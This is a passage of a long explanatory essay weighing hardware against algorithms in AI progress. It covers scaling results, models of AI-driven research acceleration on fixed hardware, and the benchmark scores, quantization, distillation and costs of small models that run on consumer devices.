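The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. Epoch's total is still 6.5 times as large, and the difference could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation. At a budget of 10^16 operations, which an ordinary graphics card can perform in minutes or hours, the gain over the same period may have been only about twentyfold. Ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have brought a 32-fold gain.

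The measured speed of progress also depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger modern Transformers with the same design. Compared with LSTMs, they seem to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they don't improve, because their advantage stays twofold. The apparent gain over LSTMs arises only because developers buy more hardware, which LSTMs use less and less efficiently.

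The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments on models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. A small change in the measured trend would alter it considerably, although most of the gains still depended on scale when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way. Few people still study LSTMs, and more effort at tuning them might narrow the gap. The researchers didn't test better data, and their study ends in 2023.

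The finding weakens one argument about small machines. Much of the progress that seemed to come from algorithms replacing hardware came from algorithms making better use of more hardware, and a programmer with a single computer gained relatively little. But the finding may reflect what developers wanted more than what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies were planning for ever larger machines, so they had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for other methods. If hardware had stopped improving in 2012, researchers might have discovered different methods.

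### Sutton's lesson and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known argument for hardware is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress eventually stalled. Others then succeeded with simpler, more general methods that could use far more computation. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.

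Sutton argued against hand-written knowledge, not against good algorithms. The general methods he recommended, search and learning, are themselves algorithms, and he valued them because they keep improving as computers get faster. Gundlach's results fit this very well, since the Transformer succeeded by making better use of larger machines. Hippke's 1994 PC fits less well, because although cheap hardware may have been necessary to discover how to play good chess, the resulting program didn't need it. Sutton explained how researchers find methods that work, which is a separate question from how small a machine can run them.

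Yudkowsky made the case for algorithms again in 2021, in a reply to people who used the brain's processing power to forecast when AI would arrive. His example was Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that human-level AI would need about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by around 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation AI requires depends on how much its builders know. A forecast therefore needs estimates of how fast computers improve, how fast knowledge improves, and how much computing power is enough at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first, but Yudkowsky thought almost nothing was known about the third, so even a good graph could not show when AI would arrive.

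He was nevertheless confident that people who really understood the problem could build a human-level mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons was that a designer with fast processors can use methods that are not available to a brain. Because neurons are slow, a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can carry out a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always do the work of one fast one, because 999 of them have to wait if each step in a calculation needs the result of the previous one.

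Yudkowsky's argument doesn't estimate how much hardware is needed, and it is also a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that a small machine is enough. If the hardware requirement depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, nobody can say how far it will fall. Past progress in chess programs and language models at least shows how fast it has fallen for particular tasks.

### Better software on fixed hardware

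Economists and forecasters have revived the old dispute in a new form because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. They ask whether these systems could keep improving their own algorithms without more hardware. If so, today's computers might eventually run much more capable minds. Mahoney's bound limits what a program can learn about the world by rewriting itself, but not how much faster it can become.

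In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, a rate that would multiply them about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes. Yudkowsky asked whether an improvement in AI leads to more or less than one further improvement of the same size. If every step requires exponentially more thought, the process dies out, however clever the AI is.

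In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published two attempts to measure this. In the earlier paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. They assumed that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more work. If r is greater than 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and progress speeds up.

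A simple version of the model shows how much depends on r. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

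Eth and Davidson estimated that r is between 1 and 4. In the later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed the chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. Estimates from other data are similarly spread out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

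The chess figure is below 1 and the others are above it, but all their ranges include values close to 1, so past data can't settle whether the process would speed up. Researchers also had more computers every year over the period the data covers, so some of the progress attributed to research effort in the models may have come from hardware. Gundlach's results make this a serious possibility.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

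AI researchers need ideas, but they also need computers to run experiments. Having a thousand times as many researchers might help little if they all had to wait for the same machines. How much they would help depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, for example by predicting results or choosing better tests.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. A high value means that either input can easily replace the other, and a value of 0 means that the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

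A common formula for research output, with equal weights on computing C and labour L, is

output = (½ C^p + ½ L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L. Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1. Now increase labour to 1,000 units and leave computing at 1:

| Elasticity σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
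| 2.58 | 330 |

With σ at 0.5, even a million units of labour would not quite double the output. Depending on σ, a thousandfold increase in thinking power could therefore raise output hardly at all or by a factor of several hundred.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that number. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic calculation gives σ = 2.58, which would allow researchers to replace a great deal of computing.

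Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments have to get bigger as models do. If the best model takes ten times as much computation to train, the same research computers can run only a tenth as many full-size experiments. When they counted experiments of this kind instead of raw computation, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

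The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are too weak to distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. But a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. The basic result is also less secure than it seems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in a different way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the important threshold of 1.

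AI researchers could avoid the bottleneck if they learned enough from small experiments. The same computers can run a thousand times as many tests if each is a thousandth of the full size. But small tests are least informative about the kind of improvement that has mattered most. On a small model, the Transformer was only moderately better than an LSTM, so an AI confined to small experiments might have rejected it or missed its importance.

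### Two calculations from autumn 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to speeding itself up. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. They estimated that one more point on the scale takes about 15% better algorithms, which in turn take about 15% more research effort. A one-point improvement in an AI must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to offset the extra effort needed for the next point.

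Cunningham and colleagues compared this with reports from Anthropic's engineers that they were four times as productive with the company's AI. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%. The researchers thought the engineers had probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower still, but they also thought it was rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

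Even if the threshold is reached, the acceleration might not last. If a training run spends half its time on each of two processes, and AI makes one of them a thousand times faster, the whole run becomes only about twice as fast. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can at most double its speed by using the chip better. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts for reasons like these.

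Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress that the Forethought papers combined. In those papers, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI has to become able to do more of the tasks involved in research, because the tasks that still need people would otherwise limit the pace of research. It also has to do each task with less computation, because a fixed supply of computing is divided among more tasks as AI takes them on.

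Tadepalli calculated a return for progress on new tasks and another for progress in efficiency. Both must be above 1 for research to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The return is 3.45 for new tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, and that need is the main reason other people doubt that an explosion could happen on fixed hardware.

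Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its rate of improvement mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency means how much work a given amount of running compute can do, so it also determines how small a machine could be. A thousandfold gain would let one chip do what now takes a thousand, provided its memory was large enough. An AI that improved mainly by learning new tasks would become more capable without needing less hardware.

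## What small machines can do now

Working systems are the most direct evidence in the dispute, because they show what one computer can do without anyone having to convert synapses to operations per second or make a forecast. By December 2026 anyone could download language models that run on a phone, a laptop or a single gaming graphics card. The best of them beat the strongest models of a year or two earlier on several hard tests.

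Memory usually determines which machines can run a model. To write each token, the computer has to read some or all of the model's parameters, so it needs to keep them close to the processor. Developers commonly release parameters as 16-bit numbers, and at that size a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Rounded to 4 bits each, the same parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes and leave room for the text the model is working on.

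### Scores on a phone, a laptop and a gaming card

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard even for people who can search the web. Guessing gets 25%. OpenAI tested experts with PhDs in 2024, and they got about 70%. The last two columns below give the score of the best model of any size one year and two years before each small model came out.

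| Machine | Model | Memory at 4 bits | Score (%) | Best a year earlier | Best two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | 2 GB | 61 | 54 | 35 |
| Laptop | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, April 2025 | 8 GB | 69 | 47 | 31 |
| Gaming card | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 16 GB | 74 | 54 | 35 |
| Gaming card | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | 14 GB | 89 | 87 | 54 |

Epoch AI collected all of these scores except Qwen3.8's, which comes from its maker, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The score of 31 is from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, slightly less than two years older than the laptop model. All four small models beat the best model of the year before. The margin in the last row is only two points, partly because both scores are close to the maximum.

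The phone-sized model has 4.2 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, although OpenAI has never confirmed the number. If that figure is right, GPT-4 in 2023 had about 430 times as many parameters as the small model that reached its score about two years later. A working system gives only an upper limit on the hardware an ability needs, and a smaller system with the same ability lowers that limit.

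Part of the improvement comes from taking longer to answer. GPT-4 answered at once, while most newer models write out a long chain of reasoning first. A model with a 430th of the parameters that writes 430 times as many tokens does roughly the same amount of calculation, but on a much smaller machine.

Newer models for phones and laptops have since come out. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* announced two phone models, E2B and E4B, and larger versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The E stands for "effective". In the previous generation, phone models with 5 and 8 billion parameters ran in about as much memory as models with 2 and 4 billion, according to Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*. In June, Google added a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, reported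 that it performs close to the 26-billion version. That larger version had ranked sixth among the world's open models in April on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. According to VentureBeat, an even smaller laptop model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 81.2 on a test of knowledge in many languages, compared with 78.2 for an OpenAI model 13 times its size.

The strongest results come from models that need a gaming card. Qwen compared its 27-billion-parameter model with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026:

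| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| Writing a whole software project (NL2Repo-Bench) | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Programming tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Specialised knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

The small model's lead on SWE-bench Pro is doubtful because Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the test and reran the other models, but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. The small model falls furthest behind on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks obscure questions from many academic fields. A small model should do worst there because each parameter can store only a few bits.

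### Qwen4 on a graphics card from 2020

On 3 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the newest model that runs on a single graphics card. The headline of Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) puts it close to GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's current models. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running it at home, reports a score of 61.8 on DeepSWE 1.1, a test of programming without step-by-step help. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 in August, and Qwen3.6-27B, from April, scored 13.3. The three models need similar amounts of memory, so nearly all of that gain came from better training and design. Qwen4 still has plenty of room to improve, since it scored only 21.2 on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1.

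The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its designers divided most of the network into small groups called experts, and the program picks a few experts for each token. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters in total because the model also has a large table of text patterns. The program looks up only a few rows at a time, so the table can stay on an ordinary solid-state disk.

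Mark Bartlett, a hobbyist, tried this on his own cards. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, he reports that an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, generated about 127 tokens per second with the table kept off the card. Forcing the table onto the card made generation 60 times slower. A cheaper card with 12 gigabytes reached 34 tokens per second. So keeping rarely used knowledge on a disk, as in the argument over the Intel 286, works in practice.

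A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. At Bartlett's speed this comes to

2 × 3 × 10^9 × 127 = 7.6 × 10^11 operations per second.

This is less than a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and about a 13,000th of Kurzweil's. So a program can write working software, a job that takes people years to learn, with far less processing than either estimate. The comparison doesn't refute the estimates, because Qwen4 can't do everything a brain does.

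The top-end PC of 2007, at 10^11 operations per second, could in theory have written about 17 tokens per second, but memory speed would have limited it to six or seven, about as fast as a person reads. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to fetch at least 1.5 gigabytes for every token, and PC memory then delivered roughly 10 gigabytes per second. The PC would also have needed more than 20 gigabytes of memory, which only expensive workstations could hold, and reading 100,000 tokens of existing program code would have taken over an hour and a half. These figures are best cases, but they suggest that Minsky was right about at least some skilled mental work, and that there was a considerable hardware overhang in the middle of the dispute.

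### Six to twelve months behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the delay more systematically by comparing the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any size. It used four measures, two of them tests of knowledge and reasoning. It found that anyone with an RTX 5090, which then sold for under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

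More recent measurements cover open-weight models of all sizes, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of six to seven months for computer security and about seven months for working out from photographs how furniture fits together. These figures suggest that the delay depends on the skill, but they don't show how long models that run on consumer hardware take to catch up, because many open-weight models are far too large for a gaming graphics card.

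Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer than the scores imply. *Bench maxed*, a post on the download page for Qwen3.8-27B, made a related complaint that Qwen had set the model to think for a very long time by default, which raised its scores but added time that the published results leave out. Another user replied that the previous twelve hours with the model had been "life changing".

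The extra thinking adds the most time on weak hardware. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* (Sagrista) reports that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 wrote only about 4.5 tokens per second on a machine whose graphics card couldn't hold the whole model. Qwen advises users to allow up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning for Qwen3.8, which also has 27 billion parameters. At 4.5 tokens per second, that much reasoning would take about 16 hours.

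People who use these models for real work mostly describe them as useful but limited. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote a popular program for running models on personal computers, said in June 2026 that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks. He described the tasks as small and mundane, "nothing really impressive" (quoted in Willison 2026). Sagrista found that the small models contain less knowledge than the very large ones but come very close to them when they have suitable tools. A model that can search the web doesn't need to store everything it might look up, but it then depends on other people's computers.

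### Rounding the parameters

The simplest way to shrink a model is to store its parameters less precisely. The program takes a small block of parameters, chooses a step size that covers their range, and stores each parameter as a whole number of steps. Four bits allow 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If the step is 0.05, a parameter of 0.2317 becomes 5, which the computer reads back as 0.25. The errors in individual parameters are large, but each result depends on thousands of parameters, and many of the errors cancel out.

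Reducing a model to 4 bits can make its file much smaller. The full version of Qwen3.6-27B is 55.6 gigabytes, while a mostly 4-bit version is 16.8 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). The loss in quality can be small. AxionML's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-NVFP4* reports that reducing a similar model to 4 bits lowered its score from 85.3 to 84.0 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 93.3 to 91.4 on another test.

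Developers can reduce the loss further by rounding the parameters during training, so that the network adjusts to the rounding errors. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced versions of Google's models trained this way for phones and laptops.

Rounding can shrink a network only so far, because each parameter starts with just 16 bits. Unsloth's "1-bit" version of Qwen4 takes 9.8 gigabytes without the lookup table, which averages more than 2 bits per parameter because some parts of the network can't be rounded as much as others. If a network already stores two to four bits of knowledge in each parameter, further rounding has to remove some of that knowledge. Reduced precision therefore makes a machine perhaps four to eight times smaller, which is valuable to someone with one graphics card but far short of a factor of a thousand.

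### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." From the text alone, the small model learns that the next word was "Canberra". A large model might give "Canberra" a probability of 92%, "Sydney" 5% and "Melbourne" 2%. Trained on those numbers, the small model also learns that "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are plausible mistakes and that "banana" is not. A simpler version trains the small model on the large model's written solutions to many problems.

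The Chinese company DeepSeek tested the simpler version in January 2025. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, its own 671-billion-parameter model. In Epoch AI's data, the ordinary Qwen model of that size scores 47 on GPQA Diamond, and the one trained on these examples scores 62. DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason by trial and error, without examples from a larger model. That model reached 55. The small network evidently had the capacity for the better skills, but they were much harder to produce by trial and error.

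Teaching a model a skill also takes less computing than discovering the skill. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing that its full training process would have needed and gave better results. So the computing a small model needs to run is evidence about the size of machine that can use a skill, but the computing used to train it may greatly understate how much was needed to discover the skill. Large machines contributed to any general model on a phone in 2026, if only because large models helped to filter or write its training text.

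A smaller model can also match or beat an older, larger one. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a predecessor with 397 billion parameters scored 76.2. A one-point difference means little, and OpenAI had said two months earlier that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training. Even a tie is informative, though, because the larger model takes up 807 gigabytes and the smaller one 55.6.

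### Seven million parameters and a chess program

The models above are small only by the standards of language models. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published *Less is More*, which describes a network with about 7 million parameters that she called the Tiny Recursive Model. At one or two bytes per parameter, it would fit into the 16 megabytes of memory that a 286 can address.

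The network solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It has only two layers. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and some working notes, all stored as lists of numbers. In each round, it updates the notes several times and then revises the answer. Running the same two layers hundreds of times gives it some of the benefit of a very deep network without having to store one.

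The network solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, had scored about 16% and 1%. In 2025 the network outscored most large models, but large models have since overtaken it by a wide margin.

Its training explains much of this success. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on several hundred other puzzles and on the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not on the answers to the test puzzles. She made up to a thousand altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours or turning the grids. To solve a test puzzle, the program answers many altered copies of it and submits the two most common answers. Training took four H100 chips about three days, or at most 10^21 operations, which is little for a language model but a lot for a network with 7 million parameters.

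The program also gives every copy of every puzzle its own label, a list of 512 numbers that it learns during training. The labels contain more than 400 million numbers in total, which the figure of 7 million excludes. A later analysis, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the network solved no puzzles when given a blank or random label. So someone has to train the network on a puzzle's examples before it can solve that puzzle, whereas a person can look at an unfamiliar puzzle and work out the rule. The voting added about 11 percentage points to the score.

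Chess programs clearly show superhuman ability on small hardware. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw against strong human players. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, while Deep Blue had examined about 200 million. Free programs on an ordinary phone now beat every human player.

The chess program and the Tiny Recursive Model are both specialised systems, not general intelligences. Each works on a kind of problem that a person has already stated completely, with a small board or grid, no missing information and a definite right answer. A program can easily practise such problems millions of times. Most human work lacks these advantages, and much of it consists of deciding what the problem is. A chess program can't play draughts or explain to a beginner why a move was bad. Adding more specialised programs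 to the phone lets it solve more kinds of problem, but only the kinds those programs were built for.

Narrow programs can make a general machine smaller. A language model on a phone doesn't have to learn to play chess well, because it can pass the position to a small chess program on the same phone. A small general machine could have superhuman skills in many narrow areas this way, provided that it used each tool at the right time.

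### The scale of the frontier

While small models improved, the leading companies built larger machines. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. A gaming card performing 10^14 operations per second would need about 160,000 years to do the same. Training even a small model is far beyond a home computer. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the usual estimate, training a 27-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 1,800 years on the same card.

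Spending has grown to match. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending at the big technology companies that build data centres has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion combined in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026).

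These sums are a poor measure of how large a single mind has to be. Much of the money pays for computers that serve huge numbers of customers at once, and a large share of the rest goes to experiments. A company with a billion users would need many machines even if each conversation ran on one the size of a phone.

The companies still find that larger models are better. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B alongside a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many. The small one is free to use, but according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, customers whose projects need more advanced reasoning will likely move to the large one, which successful businesses have to pay to use. If the small model could do everything the large one does, Alibaba would have little reason to build and run the large one. This evidence covers only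 the methods of 2026, so it doesn't show how small a model could be with better ones.

### What a piece of expert work costs

A large machine may quickly do a task that takes a person a day. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take one of the world's experts about a day or less. Several of the model's answers were first marked wrong, but the researchers then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

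Even at $50 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time costs $400, more than 130 times as much as the model's answer. But the physicists had chosen clearly stated problems with a single correct result, and finding such problems is a large part of research.

Harder work costs more. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents so that quantum computers could not forge the signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Epoch AI found a cheaper example in October 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions without those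 fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

These prices depend on both the number of chips used and how long they ran, so they don't show how large the machine was. Suppose that renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour. A $3 physics calculation could then use one chip for an hour or 60 chips for a minute. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so a company spreads each copy over many chips and has many customers share them, which means each customer pays only a small part of the cost of a large machine. At the same rental price, the money spent on the HAWK attack would have covered about 550 chips for all 60 hours. That is much more hardware than a home computer has, but only about a 180th of the Colossus cluster.

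Prices also change for reasons unrelated to computation, so a price can fall tenfold without the machine getting any smaller. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms and more efficient chips account for some of the fall, and economic forces such as competition between sellers account for the rest. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or charge far more than the electricity and chips cost because nobody else offers anything as good.
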